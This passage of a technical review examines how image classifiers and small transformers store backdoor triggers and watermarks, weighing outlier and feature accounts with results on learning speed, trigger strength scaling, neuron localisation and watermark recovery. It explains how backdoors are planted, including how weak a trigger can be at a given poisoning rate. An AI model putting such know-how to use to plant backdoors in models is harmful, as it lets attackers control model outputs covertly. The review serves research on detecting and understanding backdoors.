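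With the right balance between the terms, the method gets every fact right and still learns the rule as well as it can. In one case, where 10% of the examples were facts, its error on new inputs was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The facts and the examples of the rule had the same input distribution, so the learner uses surplus capacity to memorise facts even though their inputs are not outliers. This is close to the situation in DAWN. A copy trained on fresh inputs should learn the rule and miss most of the facts, because a stored fact hardly changes the original's answers to other inputs.

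Farné and colleagues also built a version from CIFAR-10 in which cats and dogs followed the rule and cars had random labels. Kernel methods with a fixed similarity measure still showed a trade-off between the two errors. Deeper networks, which learn their own representations, largely avoided it, although the theory does not yet explain how.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) looked for signs that networks store memorised labels as separate entries in a lookup table, as the kernel example might suggest. They trained 20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, changing only the starting parameters. The networks' predictions came to match almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions became more confident as training went on, but also differed more from one network to another.

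This suggests that there is no shared rule to test with a new abstract picture. Two watermarked networks may agree on all 100 of the owner's pictures and give different, confident answers to a new one. The comparison is inexact because a watermarked network trains on mostly correct labels, which may lead networks to respond similarly in some ways even to strange pictures.

Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes through a larger dataset, although the random labels of the additional images had nothing to do with those already there. The number of times a network had to see each of $n$ images to reach 95% training accuracy roughly followed

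$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

For random labels, $a$ was about 35 and $b$ about 75,000. That gives about 59 presentations per image with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000.

Multiplying by $n$ gives a total of $an+b$ presentations, which may explain part of the effect. The second term looks like a fixed start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or 700 training steps, that larger datasets spread over more images. It was nearly the same for correct labels, random labels and images of random pixels. Attri and Guth do not identify a cause, and they trained only one fairly small network for each combination of settings. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the benefit of a larger dataset remained for random labels but disappeared for the larger sets of random pixels. A network that stored each label separately, as in a table, would not behave like this,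 so even a trigger with an arbitrary label may be easier or harder to memorise depending on what else the network is learning.

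## Evidence that a trigger is learned as a feature

The main rival to the outlier account is the feature account, in which a network learns a trigger as a feature that helps predict a label, just as it learns whiskers or wheels. If the feature account is correct, claim 3 is wrong. Most of the evidence again comes from research on backdoor attacks with pattern triggers.

### How quickly networks learn triggers

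Networks usually fit mislabelled images late in training. A photograph of a truck labelled "frog" pushes the parameters one way while thousands of correctly labelled trucks push them the other way, so the network first learns to recognise trucks and only later learns the exception. If it treated marked images as exceptions too, we would expect it to learn them late.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They added each of nine published triggers in turn to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tracked the average loss on marked and clean images. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the marked images during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the triggers, it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on marked images fell faster when the trigger worked more reliably and when more images were marked. At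 least two of the nine attacks leave the labels correct, so the contrast with mislabelled images applies only to the others.

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in most of their tests of three triggers at various strengths and marking rates. The exceptions involved the small patch from *BadNets*. The loss on images with this patch sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the network eventually gave the chosen label to most marked test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a small patch is not very robust to augmentation, the random changes, such as cropping, that many training routines make to each image. Li and colleagues trained without augmentation, which may be why they saw no such exception. They mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean images early in training, but note that it tested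 only simple *BadNets* attacks.

To explain the speed, Wu and colleagues measured how well the training images agree about the direction in which each parameter should move:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{(\text{mean gradient})^2}{\text{variance of the gradient}}$$

Suppose 100 marked images each push a parameter by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1, and the pushes add up to about 100. If the pushes had the same spread but averaged zero, as they might with random labels, the ratio would be 0 and the total would typically be only about 10 in either direction. For a trigger blended into the whole image, the ratio was much higher for marked images than for clean ones at every strength and marking rate tested, especially in the early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the shared label, which pulls all the marked images towards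 the same class.

This explanation fits the feature account, but it also makes speed a poor test of it, because speed depends partly on how many images push the network in the same direction. For one of the attacks that leave labels correct, Wu and colleagues examined the 500 training images with the lowest loss early in training. All 500 carried the trigger when the attacker had marked 10% of the training images, but none did when the attacker had marked 5%. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, and this attack marks only images of the chosen class, so at the higher rate every image of that class probably carried the trigger.

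A network can also memorise a picture's label quickly if it sees the picture often enough. Attri and Guth's networks needed about 36 presentations per image to fit 50,000 random labels. Each abstract picture in Adi and colleagues' trigger set appears about ten times per epoch, so at that rate the network would fit it in about four epochs. The comparison is rough because Attri and Guth's networks trained only on random labels, with no correctly labelled images among them. But many clean images still have a high loss after four epochs, so the network could well fit a picture with an arbitrary label before it fits them.

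The reverse happened with the small patch, which the network learned slowly but still recognised on new images. Fast learning is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a trigger to be a general feature.

### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. For example, if someone adds a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else, an ordinary ImageNet classifier may label it "tennis ball". The ball overrides the rest of the picture, as a trigger would, even though nobody tampered with the training data. Similarly, adding deer antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to label them "deer".

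Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a natural-looking trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the resulting dataset was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat if the picture contained a hat. The same dataset could, in principle, have arisen without an attack if some people had photographed their cats in hats.

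A training algorithm receives only images and labels, so it will produce the same range of networks from two identical datasets, even if an attacker made one of them. How the hats got into the dataset therefore cannot affect whether a network memorises them or learns them as a feature.

This is a good argument for treating planted and natural patterns alike, but it doesn't show that networks learn either kind as a feature. Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise many rare natural images, so they might memorise a rare planted pattern too. The argument also doesn't refute claim 1 for many watermarks. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar dataset may not know which patterns are natural, but the owner of a digit classifier can check that the corners of ordinary digit images are always dark.

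The paper's measurements bear more directly on claim 3. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image contains a red square. They then train many networks on random subsets of the data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on an image that has the feature but was not in the training subset, when exactly $k$ other images with the feature were. The output here is the margin, roughly how far the score for the image's label is ahead of the other scores. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

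$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave all of these images the same label and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more marked images a network had trained on, the higher its margin for the chosen label on marked images it had not seen. The outputs on clean images stayed the same. As with the marked digits in *BadNets*, recall of training images cannot explain the higher margin, so claim 3 is wrong for this trigger.

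Khaddaj and colleagues accept that their own detector needs an assumption. Instead of latent separability, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that at a chosen $k$ it is stronger than every other feature carried by the same number of images. They reason that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. If $g$ is low with no marked images and high with all of them, it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

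The assumption was tested on eight attacks by ranking the training images by estimated trigger strength. In seven attacks, a marked image outranked a clean one at least 97% of the time, but in the eighth the figure was only 60.9%. The trigger in that attack was on 5% of the images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 marked images. Networks trained on that many had already learned the trigger so well that another example made no difference, and its estimated strength was close to zero. With subsets of 30%, the figure rose to 99.3%. A successful trigger has to be strong at some number $k$ of marked training images, but not necessarily at the $k$ used in a given test.

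The detector based on this assumption did well where some outlier methods failed. In one attack, a network trained on the marked data correctly classified only 19.9% of marked test images. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the images their detector flagged and retrained the network, its accuracy on marked images was 85.1%, compared with 31.0% using spectral signatures and 19.7% using activation clustering. However, the results of a rival method weaken the support this gives the feature account. That method assumes only that marked images don't help a network classify clean ones, and it reached 86.2% and did better than their detector in six of the eight attacks.

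### A neuron that becomes a trigger detector

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows how training can create a trigger feature, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Before poisoning, the data are a Gaussian mixture of two classes, each a cloud of points with bell-shaped noise around its centre. An attacker then takes a fraction $\pi$ of the first class, shifts every point by the same amount in the same direction (the trigger), and gives these points the label of the second class.

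When the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the two class centres, two coordinates are enough: $t$ along the trigger and $s$ along that line. We measure both in standard deviations of the noise.

| Group | Share of the training data | Centre $(t,s)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, first class | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $(0,\,S)$ | $+1$ |
| Ordinary inputs, second class | $1/2$ | $(0,\,-S)$ | $-1$ |
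| Marked inputs | $\pi/2$ | $(A,\,S)$ | $-1$ |

$A$ is the strength of the trigger, and $S$ measures how far apart the classes are. The learner is a single quadratic neuron, so called because it squares one of its inputs:

$$f=w_s\,s+w_t\,t+\frac{\beta}{2}\,t^2+c$$

The model predicts the first class when $f$ is positive and the second when it is negative. Training chooses $w_s$, $w_t$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared difference between $f$ and the label. In the linear regime, $\beta$ is fixed at zero, which represents a network whose internal features hardly change from their random starting values. In the feature-learning regime, $\beta$ is also trained, and the neuron squares the coordinate that matters for the trigger.

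Without marked inputs, $t$ has the same distribution in both classes. Neither $t$ nor $t^2$ helps to predict the label, so both get a weight of zero. The clean neuron is $f=S\,s/(1+S^2)$. It gives marked inputs an average score of $S^2/(1+S^2)$, but their label is $-1$, so the average correction they call for is

$$-1-\frac{S^2}{1+S^2}=-\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}$$

When marked inputs are rare, the weight of each new term is approximately its covariance with the correction divided by its own variance. Compared with ordinary inputs, marked ones have an average $t$ that is higher by $A$ and an average $t^2/2$ that is higher by $A^2/2$. The variances of these two terms are 1 and 1/2. Since marked inputs make up $\pi/2$ of the data,

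$$w_t\approx-\frac{\pi A}{2}\cdot\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2},\qquad \beta\approx-\frac{\pi A^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}$$

Both weights are negative, so a large $t$ lowers the score and moves the answer towards the second class. The squared term now detects the trigger. It had no weight in the clean neuron and gained one only because of the marked inputs.

A typical marked input has $t=A$, so the linear term changes its score by $w_tA \propto \pi A^2$ and the squared term changes it by $\beta A^2/2 \propto \pi A^4$. These approximations hold only while the changes are small. In the exact solution, the effect levels off as the trigger gets stronger, but when marks are rare, the success rate still depends only on $\pi A^2$ in the linear regime and only on $\pi A^4$ in the feature-learning regime.

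If the attacker marks 100 times fewer inputs, $A^2$ must be 100 times larger in the linear regime to keep the success rate the same, so the trigger must be 10 times stronger. In the feature-learning regime $A^4$ must be 100 times larger, and the trigger needs to be only $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$ times stronger. For $S=1.5$, where the clean neuron classifies about 93% of ordinary inputs correctly, a success rate of 90% requires the following trigger strengths:

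| Share of the first class that is marked | Linear regime | Feature-learning regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 250.7 | 18.8 |

Seddik and Seddik suggest that this helps explain why planting a backdoor in a language model seems to take a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, although in their theory a rarer trigger must still be stronger.

With a trigger strength of 6, the marked inputs are obvious outliers, forming a cluster six standard deviations from the ordinary ones. The neuron has not memorised any of them. It has only four adjustable parameters, far too few to store thousands of examples, and its success rate was measured on inputs that were not in the training data. A separate cluster can therefore be learned as a feature. The same is true in the linear regime, although the trigger must be stronger.

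The theory also confirms that a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of separate parts. The neuron adds all its terms into a single score, yet in both regimes marked inputs change its accuracy on ordinary inputs only by order $\pi^2$. To first order, the small shift in the boundary reduces accuracy on one class by as much as it raises accuracy on the other.

Here too, whether a copy inherits the detector depends on its training targets. A copy trained on ordinary inputs with correct labels has $\beta=0$, while one that fits the original's exact scores recovers $\beta$, because ordinary inputs also vary along the trigger direction. So Claim 5 can hold or fail for a trigger that the original has learned as a feature.

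To check the scaling, Seddik and Seddik estimated class means and covariances from pairs of image classes: 3s and 8s in MNIST, pullovers and coats in Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds in CIFAR-10. They trained the neuron on Gaussian samples with these means and covariances, not on the images. The required trigger strength followed roughly $\pi^{-1/2}$ in the linear regime and $\pi^{-1/4}$ with feature learning. In a separate experiment on these datasets, neural networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every marking rate tested.

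Some of the results fit the theory less well. With MNIST statistics, a weak trigger and 1% of the class marked, the reported success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. But accuracy on ordinary inputs also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts almost no difference. The trigger detector is therefore unlikely to be the only difference between the two models.

The theory also fixes the direction that the neuron squares, but a real network has to find it. Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction, with 10% of the class marked. Its overlap with the trigger direction, where 1 is perfect alignment, was 0.95 for a trigger strength of 4 and 0.64 for a strength of 16. The success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best any direction could achieve.

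Partial alignment is enough for the more favourable scaling if the overlap is above roughly $\pi^{1/4}$. This threshold is 0.56 when 10% of the class is marked, so an overlap of 0.64 is only just above it. The threshold falls to 0.1 when 0.01% is marked. A random direction among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with the trigger. A neuron with a frozen random feature would therefore barely respond to the trigger, and training has to move the feature before the more favourable scaling applies.

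### Other patterns that get the same answer

If a network has learned a general feature, it should also respond to inputs that differ slightly from the training trigger. Wu and colleagues tested this by training networks with a small patch and then moving it. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to the patch in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. On CIFAR-100, this preference for the same row disappeared. For patterns spread across the whole image, strong versions usually triggered the backdoor at test time even if the network had trained on a weaker one, while weak versions often failed.

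Wu and colleagues did not adjust these patterns to suit a particular network, so the successes are good evidence that the response does not depend on exact pixels. The failures show that the learned feature can be much more specific than "a patch somewhere in the picture". Networks generally tolerated more variation in the trigger when more of the training images were marked.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the training trigger activate the same backdoor. They define the backdoor direction as the change in a network's average representation of a set of clean images when the trigger is added to them. In one CIFAR-10 network, they shifted the representations of 100 clean images along this direction. The average probability of the chosen label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to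 nearly 100% at the full distance.

They then searched for small pixel changes, different for each image, that produced the chosen label and moved the representation along the backdoor direction. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 of its 255 brightness levels. Across three datasets, two types of network and four triggers, the success rate ranged from 63% to 100% and was above 90% in most cases.

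Abad and colleagues also report that alternative patterns still work more than 90% of the time after defences have reduced the original trigger to the level of chance. Their results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. After a repair method called BAN, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the alternatives on 74% to 87%. After another method, NAD, the figures were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%. They also retrained networks on alternative patterns with the correct labels. For three of the four triggers, this did little to remove the backdoor, since the patterns used in the retraining still succeeded more than 95% of the time, as did new patterns.

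These figures don't establish that the patterns use the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes, known as adversarial perturbations, can make an ordinary image classifier produce almost any label without a backdoor. Ruling out this explanation would require running the same search on clean networks. The paper's clean-network control tests only the original triggers, which produced the chosen label at about the rate of chance. This shows that the clean networks had not learned those triggers, but not that they would resist a search for new patterns.

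Another comparison in the paper adds to the doubt. Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial search that aimed for the chosen label and ignored the backdoor direction. With the same pixel limit and type of network, it did at least as well as their own method in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. For the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, the standard search succeeded 99.9% of the time and their method 99.8%. The search evidently did not need the backdoor direction to reach the label.

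Abad and colleagues reply that their method ensures that a pattern uses the backdoor, because the pattern moves the representation in the same direction as the trigger does. They find closer alignment with their method than with the standard search, but this is expected because their method rewards alignment. Moving the representation in the backdoor direction also raises the last layer's score for the chosen class, so any change that makes the network output that class is likely to have some component in that direction.

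Their definition of the "backdoor region" has a similar weakness. It includes every representation that the network assigns to the chosen label, so if that label is "airplane", the region also includes ordinary photographs of airplanes. A pattern that makes a cat resemble an airplane to the network could therefore move the cat's image into the region without using anything the network learned from the trigger.

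A fairer test would run the same targeted search on matched networks with and without the backdoor, and compare the smallest pixel changes that work. If the backdoored networks needed much smaller changes for the chosen label, but not for other labels, that would be good evidence that the trigger had left a more general weakness. Without that test, the moved patches are better evidence for the feature account than the alternative patterns are.

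### Triggers with no shared rule

A defender of the outlier account can reply that none of this evidence covers individually labelled triggers. According to Wu and colleagues, a model learns marked images quickly because they all push it towards the same class. A hundred abstract pictures with labels drawn from ten classes do not do this, and because they have no single chosen label, there is no single backdoor direction of the kind that Abad and colleagues estimate.

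Under the definition of strength used by Khaddaj and colleagues, the feature "is one of the owner's abstract pictures" should have a strength close to zero. If we leave one picture out of training, the other pictures do not help to predict its random label, so on average $g(k)$ should stay about the same as $k$ grows. The network can still give the owner's label to every picture it trained on.

The quadratic neuron learns no trigger detector if the trigger doesn't predict a label. Suppose the attacker marks equal numbers of inputs from both classes and decides each label by tossing a coin. The corrections then cancel out, and both $w_t$ and $\beta$ are zero. The marked inputs still form a cluster at distance $A$, but being in the cluster no longer predicts a label. To fit these labels, a learner would have to use whatever distinguishes each marked input from the others in the cluster.

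The evidence that triggers are learned as features therefore doesn't refute claim 3 for abstract pictures with random labels, and the pictures' high individual memorisation scores support the claim. Zhang and colleagues' unrelated images are more like pattern triggers because they share a label, even though they have no common mark.

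## Whether the trigger response sits in its own neurons

Claim 4 of the outlier account is that a network answers triggers with different neurons from those it uses for the task. This could mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of experiment:

| Version of claim 4 | Experiment that can test it |
|---|---|
| Different neurons fire | Map which neurons become active on triggers and on task inputs |
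| The network needs different neurons | Switch neurons off, or replace their outputs with those from another input ("patching"), and see which answers change |
| Different parameters store the response | Reset or retrain some of the parameters and see which answers survive |

A neuron can activate without affecting the network's output. Two responses can also depend on the same neuron but on different weights leading into it, which may have happened in Jia and colleagues' 32-neuron network.

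### Which neurons fire

Yang and colleagues compared activation maps for three kinds of trigger in a small convolutional network. The first kind was the abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues. The second came from MEA-Defender, a scheme that combines images from two task classes. The third came from their own scheme, DeepTracer, which shrinks images from four task classes to a quarter of their size, joins them into a collage and gives it a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a collage of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck gets the label "frog".

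The abstract pictures activated different neurons from ordinary images. The neurons activated by MEA-Defender's triggers overlapped much more with those activated by ordinary images, and the collages activated nearly the same neurons as ordinary images. All three watermarks still worked, with success rates on CIFAR-10 of 100% for the abstract pictures, 91.8% for MEA-Defender and 100% for the collages. A network can evidently learn a trigger response without a separate set of active neurons.

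The maps also don't show that watermarking caused the separation for abstract pictures. Abstract art has different shapes and textures from photographs, so it may activate different neurons in an unmarked network too. Collages of task images probably activate many of the usual neurons even without a watermark. Maps of an unmarked network would help settle this.

Training did change the network's outputs for the collages. In an unmarked network, these lay between the outputs for the four source classes. In the marked network, they moved close to the outputs for frogs, partly because Yang and colleagues added a loss that pulls them there.

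### Damaging the task but not the trigger response

A better test is to damage one response and see whether the other survives. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this in *BaDExpert* to build a detector for backdoor inputs. They copied a backdoored network, took a small set of ordinary images and shifted each label to the next class, so that airplanes were labelled as automobiles. They then trained the copy on these mislabelled images, none of which contained a trigger, for one epoch at a low learning rate.

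Across 12 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about half while the triggers' success rate hardly changed. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern on traffic signs and ImageNet. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, both accuracy and the triggers' success rate fell to about zero.

The experiment shows that a trigger response can survive when the network no longer classifies ordinary images correctly. It is weaker evidence that the response has its own neurons, because the training directly penalises the network's usual answers on ordinary images and affects the trigger response only indirectly, if at all. If we trained a network on wrong labels for trucks alone, its accuracy would probably fall less on birds than on trucks, but we would not conclude that the network has separate neurons for birds.

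Even a model with no hidden neurons can behave this way. The earlier linear model scores an input as $x_1-3x_2$. Training it on wrongly labelled ordinary inputs can change the first weight from 1 to −1, but it can't change the second, because $x_2$ is zero for all of those inputs. The ordinary input $(1,0)$ then scores −1 instead of 1, so the model gets it wrong. Its marked version, $(1,1)$, scores −4 instead of −2, so the model still gives the owner's "no".

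The two responses depend on different weights in this model, but they don't have to. If we rotate the inputs and weights by 45 degrees, every score stays the same, and training now changes the weights from $(2.83,-1.41)$ to $(1.41,-2.83)$. Both weights contribute to both responses and both change, yet the trigger response survives. As in Jia and colleagues' three-neuron network, the mark depends on a direction in parameter space along which training on ordinary data doesn't move the weights. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of overparameterised linear models, in which further training can make a model forget ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones.

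One of the 12 attacks, subnet replacement, gives the backdoor its own neurons by overwriting part of a finished network with a small ready-made backdoor network. This attack produced the same pattern as the other 11. To find out whether the test can detect shared neurons, one would also have to run it on a backdoor trained to share them, such as the one Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built for *Fine-Pruning*.

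### How many neurons hold a wrong label

The most detailed experiments concern label noise, meaning ordinary training examples with randomly changed labels. Such examples are a good model for in-distribution triggers such as DAWN's, but a poorer one for abstract pictures, which have no correct label. We can learn little from these experiments about pattern triggers, whose labels follow a shared rule.

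The number of examples differs too. Researchers typically change at least 5% of the labels, while Adi and colleagues used 100 triggers, equal to 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. It may be easier for a network to keep 100 exceptions separate than several thousand.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, for 50 epochs. For 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean training images, they counted how many neurons they had to switch off to change the network's prediction. At each step, they used gradients to choose the neuron that mattered most to that image and least to the rest of the training set. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image, as a neuron.

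Changing the model's answer required altering an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The neurons were scattered across the network, and those for mislabelled images were mostly in the same layers as those for clean ones.

If each of the 5,000 mislabelled training images had about five neurons of its own, the network would need some 25,000. A ResNet-9 typically has only a few thousand channels, so many channels must matter to several mislabelled images, and probably to the task as well.

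A low count may also mean that the answer is easily changed. The network has learned what trucks look like, so "truck" may be a close second for a truck labelled "frog", and a small disturbance could change the answer back to "truck". Maini and colleagues also found that accuracy on the rest of the training set was about ten percentage points higher after removing the neurons for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a clean one. This is presumably partly because they removed fewer neurons for the mislabelled images.

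The gradients are better evidence of where the memorised labels are stored. Maini and colleagues averaged the gradients for mislabelled and clean images separately and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages in each layer. If the two groups changed different parameters, the similarity would be zero, because every term in the dot product would be zero. Instead, it stayed below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30, when they say the network memorised the wrong labels. The two groups were therefore changing many of the same parameters in opposite directions. However, they also report that accuracy on the mislabelled images was below 20% until epoch 30, so much of the memorisation may have come later. The result could also be different for abstract pictures, since no ordinary image directly contradicts their labels.

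Maini and colleagues also tested where the wrong labels were stored by resetting one layer at a time to its random starting values. They froze the other layers and retrained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

If the wrong labels don't return, we can't conclude that the reset layer had stored them, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution. In one layer of an MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% during retraining and then fell below 10%.

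Training can confine a network's memorisation of exceptions to separate neurons. In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues left some neurons on for every image and reserved the rest for memorisation, switching on only a small subset of the reserved neurons for any one image. After training, they switched off all the reserved neurons. Accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on the clean training images fell only from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the clean images the network then got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. With standard dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the network still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels and had no reserved neurons to switch off.

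### A rule and its exceptions in the same neurons

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) chose a task with a known rule so that they could look for the rule and the exceptions inside each neuron. Their networks add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks train on half of the 12,769 possible sums, and a chosen share of these training examples have random wrong answers.

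The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a list of weights $u$ for the first number $a$, a list $v$ for the second number $b$ and a list $w$ for the possible answers $c$. When a network learns the rule, these lists come to resemble waves with the same frequency $\omega$:

$$u_a=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\varphi_1\Big),\quad v_b=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\varphi_2\Big),\quad w_c=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\varphi_1+\varphi_2\Big)$$

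To see how waves can add numbers, suppose that the neuron squares its input, $u_a+v_b$. The result includes the product $2u_av_b$, which contains a wave in $a+b$. Multiplying that wave by $w_c$ produces the term

$$\tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{113}\Big)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Over many neurons with different frequencies and phases, the other terms largely cancel out and the correct answer gets the highest score. Liu and Lu found that networks with ReLU neurons learn nearly the same waves.

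For each neuron, they then found the strongest frequency in $w$ and removed every other frequency from all three lists. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was nearly perfect on new sums. The removed frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but contained little of the rule. The network had stored both the rule and the exceptions, largely in different frequencies of the same neurons.

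Selecting whole neurons improved accuracy, but much less than filtering did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how regular their waves were, or by how strongly they could affect the output, and kept the highest-ranked group that did best on a separate set of sums. Filtering this group afterwards did not make up the difference, so the neurons they left out must also have held part of the rule.

One of their results does give claim 4 some support. In sufficiently wide networks, they could choose two groups of neurons with no overlap, one for the rule and one for the wrong answers. But each group only had to perform its own task well enough, so its neurons may also have contributed to the other task.

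Another experiment by Liu and Lu makes activation maps look less informative. After training, they replaced every ReLU with its mirror image, $\max(0,-z)$, so the neurons that had been active on a given input became inactive and vice versa. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, so the rule didn't depend on which neurons were active. The memorised answers did to some extent, since the network reproduced fewer of them after the change.

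We can't run the same test on an image watermark, because frequency filtering requires knowing that the rule consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable description of how a network recognises trucks. Filtering also separated the rule from the memorised answers less completely in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, accuracy on the wrong training answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, and accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

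The order of learning does not reveal separate neurons either. Liu and Lu's networks initially fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. Their explanation starts from full-batch training, in which every update uses all the training data. If $g_c$ and $g_n$ are the total gradients for the clean and noisy examples, a small update reduces the loss on each noisy example at an average rate proportional to

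$$\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{\text{number of noisy examples}}$$

and similarly for the clean ones. If the two gradients are equally long and 10% of the examples are noisy, as was roughly the case for Maini and colleagues, the numerators are equal. Each noisy example then improves nine times as fast as each clean one, even if both groups use the same neurons.

The effect was brief in an image classifier. With 5% label noise on MNIST, a network had fitted 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. After two epochs, it had fitted 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones. Random guessing would match about 10% of the labels, so the first-epoch result is weak evidence that the network had memorised anything.

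### Memorised answers that build on correct ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, asked whether a network still works out the correct answer when it gives a memorised wrong one. They trained small transformers on two tasks. In one, the models added four-digit numbers, and 5% of the 40,000 training sums had wrong answers. In the other, the models learned invented facts about people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require identifying the mentor first.

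The models initially gave the correct answers to most of the sums with wrong labels, despite never having seen those answers, and later switched to the wrong labels. Even after the switch, the correct answers did not disappear completely. Du and colleagues decoded the first digit of the answer from each layer of the addition model. In the second-to-last layer, they got the correct digit for about half of the sums with wrong labels and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, they got the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%.

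They then estimated which connections the model needed for each kind of answer, based on how much the output would change if the signal on a connection came from a different example. They kept just enough of the most important connections to reproduce, say, 99% of the original effect. The connections needed for correct answers were often a subset of those needed for memorised ones. This is less striking in the addition task, because the memorised answers there needed a very large share of all the connections, and a set that large would contain most of any smaller set by chance.

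Removing an intermediate result provides more direct evidence. In the questions about people, Du and colleagues found and removed the directions in the model's internal representation that encoded the mentor's identity. A model that simply looked up the wrong answer to the whole question would not need the mentor's identity. But the removal substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answer, though by less than it lowered the probability of the correct answer to new questions.

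They also traced a wrong answer to individual neurons in a model that had memorised $3536+4028=6108$ instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most to this error normally responded to sums between about 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On this example, its output fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the error. The model had stored the exception partly by suppressing a neuron it used for ordinary sums.

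Du and colleagues put the earlier outputs back into the upper layers of the finished model. The model then lost much of its ability to give memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly. Switching off an exception without harming the rule therefore doesn't show that the exception has its own neurons.

The network could also handle a relabelled truck by first recognising the truck and then overriding that answer. The next-digit backdoor in *BadNets* could work the same way, since it needs the original digit. An abstract picture has no correct answer to override, but the network could still reuse neurons that detect edges and colours.

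### A watermark that comes back

Some of the best evidence on how actual watermarks are stored comes from Ngo and colleagues. They planted 200 triggers in CIFAR-10 networks, then weakened the watermarks by fine-tuning the networks on other CIFAR-10 images. They then trained the networks for another 30 epochs on the ordinary images from the original training set, with correct labels. Neither stage included any triggers, but in some cases the watermark success rate climbed back to 100%.

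The ordinary images don't show which labels the owner chose for the triggers, so the networks must have kept some of that information even while they gave other answers. This argument is stronger when the trigger labels vary. With ten classes, 200 independent random labels contain about 660 bits of information, which a network is very unlikely to recover by chance. If every trigger is labelled "airplane", a general tendency to call strange pictures airplanes would be enough to restore the watermark. Ngo and colleagues tested both single and multiple labels. They also gave extracted copies the same further training, which did not bring the watermark back, so training on the ordinary images is not enough by itself.

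Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by picturing the loss as a landscape over the network's parameters. The original training ends in a valley where the network does well on both the task and the triggers. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only partway up the side, training on the original images can bring them back down. Plots of the parameters' path mostly show a sharp turn towards lower trigger loss at this stage. However, the plots reduce millions of parameters to two dimensions, and the earlier points don't always match the loss they measured.

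The linear model suggests what this might mean for storage. Suppose that the fine-tuning data call for scores four times as high as the original data do:

| Stage | Weights | Ordinary input (1, 0) | Marked input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
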